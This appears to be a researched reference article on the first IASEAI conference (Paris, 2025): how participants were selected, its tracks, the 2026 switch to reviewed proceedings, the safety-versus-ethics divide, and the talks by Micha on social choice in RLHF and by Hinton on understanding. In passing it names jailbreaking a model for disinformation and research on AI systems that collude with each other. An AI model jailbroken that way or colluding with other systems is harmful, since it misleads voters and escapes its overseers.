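# The call for papers of IASEAI '25, the first conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI

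## Who issued the call, and how participants were chosen

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) is a non-profit organisation, founded in 2024, that works on the risks and opportunities of artificial intelligence. Its name refers to both AI safety, the effort to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through failure, misuse or loss of human control, and AI ethics, the study of whether AI systems and their uses are fair, respect rights and serve the people they affect. The association held its first conference, IASEAI '25, in Paris on 6 and 7 February 2025. Before the conference, it publicly invited people to apply for a place or to propose a talk or poster. This invitation is only loosely a "call for papers", since IASEAI asked presenters for abstracts.

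### The association

IASEAI's history starts with the AI Safety Summit, an intergovernmental meeting that the United Kingdom hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. CDAC Network, a humanitarian organisation that later became an IASEAI affiliate, gives the fullest account of what followed. It says that momentum towards cooperation on AI governance stalled after the summit, and that in May 2024 a steering committee set out to create a global civil-society voice for safe and ethical AI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, chaired the committee and became the association's president. The association incorporated as a non-profit in November 2024, about three months before its first conference.

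Of the other officers, Mark Nitzberg has served as interim executive director, Julia Irwin as interim associate executive director and Loy Sheflott as general manager, and Amir Banifatemi has sat on the board. It is uncertain which of them held these posts at the time of the conference. The association has since added a Council, which develops its policies and advises on its work in community, research, policy and education.

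The best evidence on funding is a grant notice from the Future of Life Institute, *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025), published on 1 February 2025, five days before the conference opened. The institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, recommended $1.85 million for general support, which is not tied to a particular project. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026) published a second notice under the same title, this time for $1.95 million. Neither notice mentions the conference. ICT4Peace, an organisation that took part, recorded that Max Tegmark, the institute's president, was among the keynote speakers in Paris. Nothing suggests that the institute helped choose the speakers, but the connection is relevant to assessing the programme.

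According to both grant notices, in identical wording, the association wants AI systems to be "guaranteed to operate safely and ethically" and works towards this through policy, research and community-building. A guarantee is a much stronger aim than that of much safety work on current systems, which tries to make harm less likely. CDAC Network describes a strategy with the same ambition, in which the association pursues the technical foundations of "provably safe" AI and presses for enforceable rules that go beyond industry self-regulation.

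### The host and the date

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, let the conference use its headquarters and conference centre at La Muette in Paris. Its Secretary-General, Mathias Cormann, was one of the speakers. The OECD's *Artificial intelligence update and media planner* (2025), a notice of forthcoming events and publications, lists the conference first among its highlights and refers readers to IASEAI's own website for the programme and livestream. This suggests that the association ran the conference and the OECD contributed the venue and some prestige.

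Late on the morning of 7 February, while the conference was under way a few rooms away, the OECD launched a reporting framework for companies and other organisations that develop advanced AI. The framework accompanies a voluntary code of conduct drawn up through the Hiroshima Process, an initiative of the G7 group of large democracies. It is one of the existing instruments for government oversight of AI, a subject researchers had come to the conference to debate.

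IASEAI evidently chose the week because of the AI Action Summit, the intergovernmental meeting on AI that opened in Paris on 10 February, and it advertised its conference as coming ahead of the summit. Some people attended both. Irene Solaiman, head of global policy at the AI company Hugging Face, shared notes for a summit presentation while she was at IASEAI '25, according to SCTY's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025), an account by an attendee who builds an AI caregiving product. The summit drew participants from over 100 countries, according to its *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign.

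### Getting a place

Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*, an entry in an online directory, preserves the wording of the invitation. The Technical University of Crete's *TUC at the inaugural Conference of the International Association*, a short notice that its professor Georgios Chalkiadakis had been invited, shares whole phrases with that entry. The shared phrases almost certainly come from text that the association circulated.

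Applicants sent IASEAI either a statement of interest or an abstract for a proposed talk or poster. The statement was presumably for people who wanted to attend, and the abstract for people who wanted to present. IASEAI then decided whom to invite, and invitees attended for free.

In this wording, IASEAI does not ask for a full paper or give a deadline, length limit or review criteria, although it may have given applicants fuller instructions on a submission form. It comes closest to a criterion when it says it hoped to convene "relevant stakeholders", including leading experts from academia, civil society, industry, media and government. The Crete version adds intergovernmental organisations and the aim of producing new strategies, solutions and standards.

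IASEAI selected work from abstracts rather than full papers. A reviewer can judge from an abstract, a summary often of a few hundred words, whether a topic belongs at the conference and whether the claimed result would interest the audience. Checking a proof or finding the flaw in an experiment takes the full text. A place on the 2025 programme therefore shows that somebody at IASEAI thought the work relevant and promising, but it is weak evidence that anybody tested it. The association had three months between incorporation and opening day, which would have left little time for a full round of peer review, in which specialists read complete papers and authors answer them. That may be why it used abstracts, though it gave no reason in the invitation.

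It is harder to establish who read the proposals. Four organisations that had people at the conference published accounts of it: ICT4Peace, SCTY, the Schwartz Reisman Institute at the University of Toronto, and the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group. The first three name speakers and describe sessions, while the Center for AI Policy wrote mostly about the politics of regulation. None of them names a programme committee or says how many proposals IASEAI received, so the acceptance rate can't be calculated from these accounts.

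The programme included over 40 talks, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The path to safe, ethical AI*, and ICT4Peace describes plenary sessions alongside specialised tracks. SCTY also mentions a poster session over lunch. Three Nobel laureates were among the keynote speakers, Geoffrey Hinton (a computer scientist), Joseph Stiglitz (an economist) and Maria Ressa (a journalist). IASEAI presumably approached such speakers directly rather than through the call for papers. Hinton spoke by video link. Russell opened the conference with a warning about the course of AI development, as Forrester's *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference Of The International Association* recounts, and also gave the closing statement.

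Only people attending in person needed an invitation. The Crete notice limits the rule to "in-person participation", and the OECD listed the conference among its public events as an all-day livestream. CDAC Network puts the 2025 audience at "thousands of participants", several times the attendance reported for the larger conference that IASEAI held a year later. The 2025 figure probably includes people who watched online.

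Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025) reports one participant's impression that the event mainly brought together people already committed to AI safety. Selection began with a statement of interest, which would tend to have that effect because sceptics of AI regulation had little reason to write one. Nobody has published a breakdown of the audience. The speakers were more varied than the remark implies. They included Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research, who talked about the environmental impact of AI, and Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face.

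### What the 2025 conference left behind

IASEAI published the programme and recordings on its website, and ICT4Peace links to both. The rest of the record is mainly what participants wrote afterwards, which varies in quality.

The Schwartz Reisman Institute and SCTY name the same five participants in the final panel, on strategic foresight, but disagree about where most of them worked. The institute places the moderator, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, at Carnegie Mellon University and the philosopher Toby Ord at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and lists Nicolas Moës as executive director of The Future Society. SCTY places Kasirzadeh at a "Global Institute for Ethical AI", Moës at the Centre for AI Safety, and Ord at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that had closed in 2024. The Schwartz Reisman Institute is more reliable on such details, but its account is slanted toward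 Hinton, Gillian Hadfield and Evi Micha, all of whom have or had ties to the institute. Only the recordings are reliable for the exact words of a talk.

The conference seems not to have published proceedings, which fits its procedure, since it collected abstracts rather than full papers. Some presenters had written papers. SCTY's author discussed one with Thema Monroe-White, on the psychosocial harms of generative AI. Presentation in Paris is little evidence of a paper's quality either way, so any such paper has to be judged by where it appeared and who reviewed it there.

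### The change in 2026

The association's second conference, IASEAI '26, worked differently. It ran from 24 to 26 February 2026 at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris and had workshops as well as talks. One workshop was a full-day session on AI governance, which Werner (2026) announced a few days beforehand in *BABL AI to Contribute to AI Governance Workshop and Panel at IASEAI’26*. More than 800 researchers from 65 countries came, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*. The article is openly admiring, so its attendance figures are more useful than its opinion of the event.

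This time the association did ask for papers. In its formatting instructions, IASEAI limited submissions to ten pages, excluding references and optional appendices, and said it would not review anything longer. Review was double-blind, so authors and reviewers did not learn each other's names. Authors had to remove their names from the manuscript and refer to their own earlier work in the third person. They could post a public draft in the meantime, as long as they did not say which conference they had sent it to.

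Reviewers judged the scientific merit of the papers before acceptance. The accepted papers then went to AAAI Press, the publishing arm of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a long-established scientific society. Its staff did editorial checks, confirming that the layout and authorship details were correct and the files complete. They also registered a DOI for each paper, a permanent identifier that still leads to the text if its web address changes.

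The online Proceedings of IASEAI Conference lists 58 items. The first 25 are all dated 15 July 2026 and run continuously from page 369 to page 723, as papers in a single volume would. They range from *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning Under Safety Filtering*, a control theory paper, to *AI Greenwashing?*, which compares AI companies' environmental policies with their actual impact. *Mind the Gap!*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, directly addresses the association's founding concern by looking for ways to unify research on AI safety and AI ethics.

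Readers need to check and cite papers from the two years differently. A 2026 paper has a fixed text, page numbers and a DOI, and it has passed a review of the full manuscript. The main gap is supporting material, because AAAI Press does not print supplementary files. It advises authors to deposit long appendices, code and data in public archives and link to them from the paper, so a reader may have to look there to follow a long derivation.

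Readers can cite a 2025 talk by its recording or programme entry, unless the speaker published a paper elsewhere. For example, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's summary, Micha's talk, *Axioms for AI Alignment From Human Feedback*, showed that a standard model for learning from people's preferences fails basic principles. Readers need a written version from outside the conference to see which principles it fails and follow the proof.

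## The topics the call named, and how safety, ethics and governance differ

Civic Tech Field Guide's copy of the invitation to IASEAI '25 does not list topics. The association described the scope as "the latest developments in AI safety and ethics", and the OECD announced the event in the same words. The programme is a better guide to the subjects, with specialised tracks on global coordination, safety engineering, disinformation, interpretability and AI alignment. The tracks show what the organisers accepted and how they grouped it, which may differ from what they asked for.

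### The five tracks

Global coordination concerns agreements between countries. A company can train a model in one country and sell it in another, and a government that regulates strictly may fear losing business to one that doesn't. Researchers ask which rules countries could agree on and how to check that each country follows them.

Safety engineering covers how to build and test an AI system so that a fault or an unfamiliar input doesn't cause an accident. The Schwartz Reisman Institute recorded discussions on controlling real-world systems and AI agents (programs that act on a user's behalf), which fall under safety engineering.

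Disinformation is false content spread deliberately. Researchers want to know how much AI lowers the cost of producing it and how such content affects public belief.

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained model and why it produces its outputs. This is hard because a neural network stores what it has learned in a vast array of numerical settings that no programmer chose.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what people intend or value. Part of the problem is technical, since training can give the system a goal slightly different from the intended one. The rest is deciding whose values should count when people disagree.

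As far as the record shows, the conference had no track on fairness, privacy or work, which is odd for an association with "ethical" in its name. Speakers did discuss bias and jobs, so the organisers hadn't ruled these subjects out.

### Where governance fits

AI safety is about preventing serious harm, and AI ethics is about fairness and rights. AI governance consists of the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that direct how people build and use AI.

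Safety and ethics are concerns, and governance is a set of tools that can be used to address either. A licensing law, for example, could require developers to test whether a model would help someone make weapons, whether it is racially biased, or both.

Researchers disagree about where governance belongs. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) sorted papers into safety and ethics, and placed governance under ethics. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) found work on inadequate governance in both fields. Ethics researchers mostly treated governance as a way to assign liability and hold developers to account, while safety researchers more often wanted it to keep systems technically reliable for as long as they are in use.

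### Two test cases

If a political operative used a language model to write thousands of false posts about polling stations closing early, the case could fall under either AI safety or AI ethics. In the keyword lists that Roytburg and Miller used to find papers, "disinformation" and "deepfakes" are ethics terms, while "AI misuse" and "jailbreaking" (getting round a model's safeguards with a crafted prompt) are safety terms. Two papers on the same posts could therefore be assigned to different fields because they use different words.

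The fields would measure different things, though. A safety researcher would test how often the model complies with such requests, with and without a jailbreak, and how much more the operative can produce with the model than without it. An ethics researcher would study which voters the published posts reached and whether those voters also stopped trusting accurate notices. A governance researcher would ask whether a legal duty on the developer or the social media platform reduced the volume of posts, and how much lawful speech it suppressed. Results can be good on one measure and bad on another. A model that refuses 99% of requests looks safe in a test, but the operative can keep asking and needs only a few successful responses, which can then be copied.

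IASEAI has kept the subject on its agenda. For the 2026 conference, AIMII, a workshop on AI, manipulation and information integrity, invited anonymous abstracts of up to 300 words.

The second case is a hospital triage model, which ranks patients by how urgently they need care. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 patients, 9,000 are from group A and 1,000 from group B, and one in ten of each group is in an emergency. The model flags 95% of the emergencies in group A and 80% of those in group B. Overall it catches 935 of the 1,000 emergencies, which a hospital might call accurate. But it misses 45 of the 900 in group A and 20 of the 100 in group B, so a patient in an emergency is four times as likely to be missed if they are from group B.

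The case is more obviously one of ethics. An ethics researcher would compare the miss rates by group and ask whether patients can challenge the ranking. The case also fits the definition of safety, since a missed emergency is a serious harm caused by failure. A safety researcher would probably start with the overall miss rate and then look for distribution shift, a mismatch between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it is used on. If the training records contained few patients from group B, the two researchers would be examining the same fault. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found this overlap in the literature, where shift is studied as a loss of performance in safety papers and as a loss of fairness in ethics papers.

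They might still disagree about the cause. According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers often trace a failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers often trace it to a social system whose past inequities the technology reproduces. If the objective is at fault, the developer retrains the model to penalize errors on group B more heavily. If the social system is at fault, the hospital also has to ask why its records on group B are so poor, and involve those patients in deciding what the model is for. A regulator could support either remedy by requiring results for each group before approving the model.

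### How other calls drew the boundaries

Three other events in 2025 published topic lists, and each divided the field differently.

The AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) is one of the two main academic venues for AI ethics. Its *Call for Papers* for the October 2025 meeting lists sixteen topics, including fairness, surveillance and privacy, markets, health, democracy, the arts, and the environmental costs of AI. Value alignment and interpretability have their own entries, but most other safety work has to fit under the single entry "Governance, regulation, control, safety, and security of AI". The list mentions neither catastrophic risk nor AI that surpasses human abilities, but the organisers called it "illustrative, not exhaustive", so a paper on either could still have qualified if it addressed an ethical or societal issue.

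A year later, the organisers grouped their topics under headings, according to the copy of the 2026 call published by AlgoSoc. They put the old entry on governance and safety under "Power, Governance, and Political Economy", with newer entries on responsibility across AI supply chains and redress for people harmed after a system's release. If anything, this grouping presented safety more clearly as part of governance. AIES (2026) also invited work that helps "reimagine the institutions, practices, and values" needed to govern AI.

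By contrast, Tokyo AI Safety 2025, a one-day event planned for April of that year, had a mostly technical list of topics. Its seven areas were two kinds of interpretability, agent foundations (which seeks mathematical grounds for AI that is safe by design), scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems too capable for people to check unaided), artificial life, governance and artificial consciousness. Ethics appeared under artificial consciousness, which covered how people and machines should treat each other. The list did not include bias, privacy, employment or disinformation, but the organisers welcomed anything that an author could convincingly connect to AI safety in Japan, and even encouraged submissions that might turn out to be irrelevant.

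The alignment track at AAAI-25, a large general AI conference held in Philadelphia from late February, came closest to combining safety and ethics. AAAI's *Call for the Special Track on AI Alignment* listed eight topics. Six are familiar to safety researchers: value alignment, scalable oversight, robustness, interpretability, superintelligence and evaluation. The other two were governance, which the call linked to "fairly distributed societal risks", and participation, a long-standing concern of ethics research that covers how affected communities can help choose the values AI systems follow. The call did not list privacy, labour or environmental impact.

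Interpretability, alignment and governance appear in some form in all three calls and in IASEAI's tracks. Disinformation is the only one of IASEAI's five subjects that none of the three named. IASEAI's subjects were therefore less unusual than the equal prominence it gave safety and ethics, and it was not the only conference to do that. PhilEvents' *CFP*, a notice for a conference at KU Leuven in Belgium in May 2025, had "Control, Governance, and Ethics" in its title. The conference's organisers wanted engineers, social scientists and humanities scholars to work on loss of control, terrorist misuse and reckless competition between developers.

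A topic list partly serves as a statement of open problems. It shows what the organisers consider in scope, and a subject that appears on several lists, as interpretability does, is one that several communities regard as unfinished. But none of these lists ranks its topics, and an entry such as "Trustworthy AI systems" doesn't specify what would count as progress. AAAI went further by attaching a question to each topic and telling reviewers to judge whether authors had evaluated their methods well enough to prove their usefulness. Even so, it isn't obvious when a question such as "How can we understand and explain the operations of AI models?" would be fully answered. Readers have to look at the research itself to find out which problem matters most, or what would solve it.

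### The case for one venue

One argument for bringing the fields together is that researchers who don't read the other field's work waste effort rediscovering its concepts, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn. They compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers, and identified seven kinds of risk that both fields study, including opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, poorly documented training data and malicious use. The language of the two sets has also grown more similar over the years, mainly because safety papers have come to read more like ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh concede that AI writing tools, which make scientific prose more uniform, may explain some of the recent change.

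Roytburg and Miller also argue that the safety and ethics communities each give governments an incomplete picture. For example, they say that the International AI Safety Report largely neglects bias and fairness, and that UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics does not engage with long-term catastrophe. They are too hard on the safety report, whose January 2025 edition has a section on bias, but the two documents do differ in emphasis.

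The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Call for Abstracts* for a symposium on AI and democratic freedoms made a similar case for "sociotechnical AI safety", which studies a system together with the people and institutions around it. The organisers wanted researchers to look ahead without fixating on what is too distant to foresee.

### The case that the fields differ

Researchers can share a venue and still disagree about aims, and Roytburg and Miller describe two such disagreements. In what they call the distraction argument, critics of safety research say that concern about speculative catastrophes draws money, talent and attention away from harms that marginalised people suffer now. Critics of ethics research make the scoping argument, that a demand for justice or inclusion is often too vague for an engineer to act on.

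The distraction argument depends on whether the two fields compete for the same resources. A donor who pays for work on loss of control might otherwise have paid for an audit of welfare software, or for neither. Legislators' attention is more clearly limited. The scoping argument is weaker for problems like the triage model, where a researcher can state the unfairness as a difference between two miss rates. It is stronger when people disagree about what the model should be for.

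Safety researchers commonly use red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, while ethics researchers audit systems in their social setting. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that safety researchers are almost alone in studying outsiders who tamper with an agent's reward signals (the scores it learns from) and AI systems that collude with each other. Ethics researchers are almost alone in studying algorithmic management of employees and people who have no way to appeal against an automated decision. Their choice of sources probably makes this contrast larger, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh drew the ethics papers from two conferences and most of the safety papers from selected laboratories and individuals.

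They also warn that any joint conference risks "compartmentalized coexistence", in which the communities share a building but stay in parallel tracks, creating "an appearance of unity" without real exchange. They prefer formats that make people argue, such as adversarial workshops, or joint work on evaluations and standards. They count IASEAI among existing efforts to bridge the communities, although Kasirzadeh is not a detached observer, having moderated the final panel in 2025.

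### How deep is the divide?

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the separation between safety and ethics research. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, searched them with 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and had a language model discard irrelevant matches. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They labelled a paper "pure" if it matched keywords from only one list, and found that 44.6% were pure safety, 45.9% pure ethics and 9.5% mixed.

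They then built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers, linking co-authors. Their main result is that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. Random networks with shuffled labels or rewired links had significantly less clustering.

Just over half of those 4,564 authors (51%) were mixed, yet the three percentages leave no room for a mixed group. For every 100 links between the two sides, 73.5% implies about 277 links within safety and 68.2% implies about 214 within ethics. That makes 491 of 591 links, which is the headline 83.1%. The calculation seems to have sorted mixed authors into one side or the other. It must have done this with at least some of them, because a paper shared by a safety author and an ethics author would count towards both their labels, so neither could be purely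 one or the other. The result therefore can't describe people "exclusively focused" on one field, as Roytburg and Miller put it. Shared papers also push co-authors towards the same label, and shuffling the labels doesn't correct for that.

Roytburg and Miller also found that a few people connect the two fields. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics. But with the labels shuffled at random the figure was 52.9%, so most of this concentration comes from the shape of the network, in which a few prolific authors connect almost everybody. They call the connection fragile because the 1% figure fell to zero when they removed the 100 best-connected authors. But 1% of the 4,564 authors is only about 46 people, fewer than the number removed, and the figure fell to zero in the random networks too.

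They also counted how many pairs of authors a short chain of co-authors could connect:

| Steps in the chain | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

At five steps, 16.9% of cross-field pairs were connected, compared with the 21.5% expected if the field labels were shuffled, which supports the idea of a gap between the fields. But ethics authors were harder to connect with each other than with safety authors. At seven steps, the difference between cross-field pairs and the average for pairs within a field was no longer statistically significant.

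The study is decent evidence that researchers tend to write papers with people who share their interests, but weak evidence that they form two separate communities with no contact. Roytburg and Miller counted co-authorship and not citations, so the study can't show whether the two groups read each other's work.

They advised IASEAI, whose Proceedings of IASEAI Conference later included the paper, to create joint tracks and workshops that require technical and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both backgrounds. They complained that the association's own call still separated the topics into tracks. The paper is dated December 2025, so they probably meant the call for the second conference, but the first conference's programme was also divided into tracks. Of its five tracks, disinformation offered perhaps the best opportunity for joint work, because researchers in both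 fields already consider the problem theirs and neither group can measure all of it alone.

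## The research presented

ICT4Peace reports that IASEAI '25 had ten keynote speakers, including Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind on the path to artificial general intelligence and Maria Ressa on the media. ICT4Peace lists six tracks rather than the five described above, with "manipulation" in place of disinformation and an added track on controlling real systems.

More than 2,000 people applied and 600 received invitations, according to *Aida shares her ethical AI expertise at IASEAI conference*, a news item from the Australian e-Health Research Centre (AEHRC). Winfield (2025), in *Professor of Robot Ethics, Alan Winfield, attends Paris conference*, puts the number invited at around 650. Roughly three in ten applicants were therefore invited to attend, and the proportion who gave talks was presumably much lower. AEHRC's figures may be second-hand, since it also reports that the UN Secretary-General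 was at the conference, apparently meaning his technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill.

Attendees who wrote about the conference covered most talks in a sentence or two. Evi Micha's talk is the easiest to examine closely because she and her colleagues had already published the mathematics behind it.

### Micha on learning from people who disagree

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to train language models. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developer uses these choices to fit a reward function that gives every response a score, and then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly.

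A single reward function has to represent everyone who gave feedback. This makes sense if people disagree only because some make mistakes, since the errors tend to cancel out. But people may also disagree because they want different things, and then fitting the function is more like holding an election. Social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, has many tests for elections.

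According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, Micha explained RLHF in these terms in Paris and criticised the standard model, the Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model. The details come from a paper she had co-written nine months earlier, *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024). It describes each response by a list of numbers, its features. Each person has a weight for every feature, and the reward they would give a response is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. The developer knows the features but not the weights, and has to choose one set of weights for the whole group.

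Unlike in an ordinary election, where the candidates can finish in any order, here they can only finish in an order that some set of weights produces, which rules out many orders. Ge and colleagues call this setting "linear social choice". It resembles a real reward model in which the developer fits only the last layer and doesn't change the earlier ones, which turn text into numbers.

Under the BTL model, the probability that a person chooses response a over response b is e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)), where r is the reward. A bigger gap in reward makes the choice more predictable. The developer looks for the weights that make the observed choices most probable. These are the weights with the lowest total penalty, where each person who prefers a to b adds a penalty of ln(1 + e^(r(b) − r(a))).

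Ge and colleagues tested this procedure against two axioms:

- **Pareto optimality:** if everyone prefers a to b, the final ranking puts a above b.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if one ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and some set of weights can produce it, that ranking is the result.

Reward fitting fails both axioms, even though Pareto optimality is a very weak demand. Pareto optimality is the unanimity condition in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951, which *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), a paper co-written by Stuart Russell, takes as the start of modern social choice theory. Arrow showed that no rule for ranking three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions unless one person dictates the result. Theorists therefore expect to give up one of the conditions, but rarely unanimity,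 which every standard voting method respects.

The six responses from Ge and colleagues' proof illustrate this with numbers. Suppose the two features are formality and detail, measured relative to a plain response, c. Two thirds of the group give formality a weight of 1 and detail a weight of 3. The other third dislike formality (−1) and don't care about detail (0). The last column shows the rewards from the BTL fit.

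| Response | Formality, detail | Rank for two thirds | Rank for one third | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2, 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.93 |
| a′ | 1.9, 1 | 2 | 5 | 0.89 |
| b | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.51 |
| b′ | 0.9, 1 | 4 | 3 | 0.47 |
| c′ | −0.1, 0.05 | 5 | 1 | −0.04 |
| c | 0, 0 | 6 | 2 | 0.00 |

Everyone prefers c′ to c, though for different reasons. The minority like it because it is slightly less formal, and the majority because it is slightly more detailed. The fitted weights are about 0.42 for formality and 0.09 for detail, which put c above c′. The fit has overruled a unanimous preference. It has also departed from a ranking that two thirds of the group share and that weights of 1 and 3 would reproduce exactly. (Ge and colleagues suggest weights of 1 and 1 for the majority, but this is a slip in a sign and doesn't affect the theorem.)

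The problem comes from the pairs on which people disagree. To reproduce a two-to-one split, the BTL model needs a reward gap of ln 2, or about 0.69. The pairs a and b, b and c, and a and c can't all have that gap, because the gap from a to c is the sum of the other two. For those three responses alone, the best compromise is to space them evenly, about 0.47 apart. Formality drops by one point from a to b and again from b to c, while detail drops only from b to c, so even spacing gives detail no weight. Adding the near-copies changes this only slightly.

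Ranking c′ above c would require giving detail more than twice as much weight as formality. Moving the weights just far enough to tie the two would lower the penalty on that pair by about 0.02 (counting votes as fractions of the group) but raise the penalty on all the other pairs by about 0.05. The weights with the lowest total penalty therefore wrongly rank c above c′. Ge and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the same failure occurs for any convex penalty, meaning one whose slope never decreases as the disagreement grows, and this includes the penalties that developers normally use.

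They first tried to repair the procedure by penalising disagreement with the majority on each pair rather than with each person, which satisfies majority consistency. But they proved that no rule using only the majority results can always respect unanimity in this setting. A response can win every pairwise vote and still have such middling features that no set of weights puts it first. The rule must then rank another response above it, and the majority results don't show whether everyone prefers the one ranked lower.

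Their own proposal, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, also uses the unanimous preferences. It works as follows:

1. Find every pair on which everyone agrees, and rule out any ranking that contradicts them.
2. Give each response a Copeland score, the number of other responses it beats by majority vote.
3. Give first place to the highest-scoring response that some permitted set of weights can put first. Fill second place in the same way, keeping the first fixed, and continue down the list.

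In the example, the scores run from 5 for a to 0 for c and follow the majority's order, with c′ above c. Some set of weights produces that order, so the rule returns it. Ge and colleagues proved that the rule always satisfies both axioms and that a computer can apply it in a reasonable time. However, two groups that each arrive at the same ranking can get a different one when they vote together.

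The first axiom is hard to dispute, since a procedure shouldn't ignore a unanimous preference. Majority consistency is more debatable, because it lets 51% of people with identical tastes decide the entire ranking, whatever the other 49% want. In the example, both the proposed rule and the BTL fit rank first the response that a third of the group like least.

It is also unclear how much the failure matters in practice. The two misplaced responses are nearly identical, and their fitted rewards differ by 0.04. Earlier work that Ge and colleagues cite found that the BTL model does satisfy unanimity when each response can receive any reward, so a model with richer features might avoid the problem. They describe their results as theoretical and did not set out to outperform existing methods.

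Later work has brought the idea closer to use. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026), from October, introduced an algorithm that violates the two axioms less often than the linear BTL model. It can handle real preference data, including incomplete rankings and cycles in which majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. This suggests that the problem isn't confined to examples built for a proof. The algorithm doesn't eliminate violations, however, and making it efficient for large numbers of responses remains an open problem. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), from November, returned to penalty-based fitting, in a setting where distances between alternatives are informative. Holliday (2025), in *Call for Submissions*, invited papers for a workshop on social choice at the association's 2026 conference, with learning from collective feedback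 among the workshop's topics.

These rules don't determine whose preferences to collect. Giada Pistilli of Hugging Face addressed that question in a poster on CIVICS, a dataset for examining the cultural values in language models. SCTY reports that her team gathered the prompts through their personal networks instead of scraping them from the web. That probably gives the prompts more cultural context, but it also makes the dataset depend on who the researchers know.

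### Hinton on whether AI understands

Geoffrey Hinton's keynote, "What Is Understanding?", was about whether AI understands much as humans do. He compared the dispute to the early arguments over climate change and urged scientists to reach a consensus, because people who misjudge what AI understands will also misjudge its risks. The Schwartz Reisman Institute has summarized his argument.

Hinton began with two traditions in AI research. Symbolic AI treats intelligence as reasoning by fixed rules, while the biologically inspired tradition treats it as emerging from learning. Language models come from the second. He argued that they adjust the meaning of each word to fit the words around it, as if words were Lego blocks that could change shape, rather than storing sentences. He thinks the brain handles language in much the same way. If understanding a sentence means doing this, language models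 understand sentences too.

He then disputed the claim that language models are only a form of autocomplete. He said that human memory also reconstructs events instead of replaying them, and gets details wrong while keeping the overall meaning. A model's mistakes therefore don't show that it lacks understanding, any more than a person's do.

Hinton's last premise was that digital models can share far more knowledge at a time than people can. Copies of a model can exchange the numerical settings that store what they have learned, trillions of bits at a time. A spoken sentence carries a few hundred bits, according to a discussion group's summary of the recording on Meetup. Hinton concluded that if intelligence is a matter of learning and sharing knowledge, AI will surpass people, which he called "very scary".

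A critic could accept everything Hinton said about words and context and still reject the comparison with people. A child learns what "hot" means partly by touching things, whereas a model trained only on text learns how the word relates to other words. And somebody who misremembers a dinner is at least misremembering something that happened to them. On Hinton's theory, meaning is the way words fit together, so a system that fits them together correctly in sentences it has never seen is not missing anything. But this argument works only for people who already accept that theory, which the critic disputes. Training on images as well as text does give a model some connection to the world beyond text.

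The warning at the end depends less on that dispute than the talk's title suggests, because copies of a model can pool what they learn whether or not that counts as understanding. The comparison in bits exaggerates the advantage, since most of the settings that two copies exchange may hold nothing new, and direct exchange requires models with matching structures. Even so, a thousand copies of a model might be able to merge what they learned in a day by that night, which a thousand people can't do.

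Hinton had discussed some of this before. In the abstract for *Two Paths to Intelligence* (Hinton, 2023), a talk at a computational linguistics conference, he promised to discuss whether neural language models understand what they produce and how digital intelligence differs from biological intelligence. In Toronto later in 2025, he made a stronger claim, that language models can have subjective experience. Nick Frosst, his former protégé and a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, responded that they were "more conscious than a rock and less conscious than a tree", according to the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week*. That exchange was about consciousness, a separate question from the one in the Paris title.

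### Ethics in the clinic

Aida Brankovic, a research scientist at AEHRC, came to the conference through the open call. She had led a project to write guidelines on the ethical risks of developing clinical decision support tools, which help clinicians diagnose or treat patients, as the triage model in the previous section does. Her team brought AI experts and clinicians together to find out what clinicians need and value when they work with patients, and based the guidelines on what it learned.

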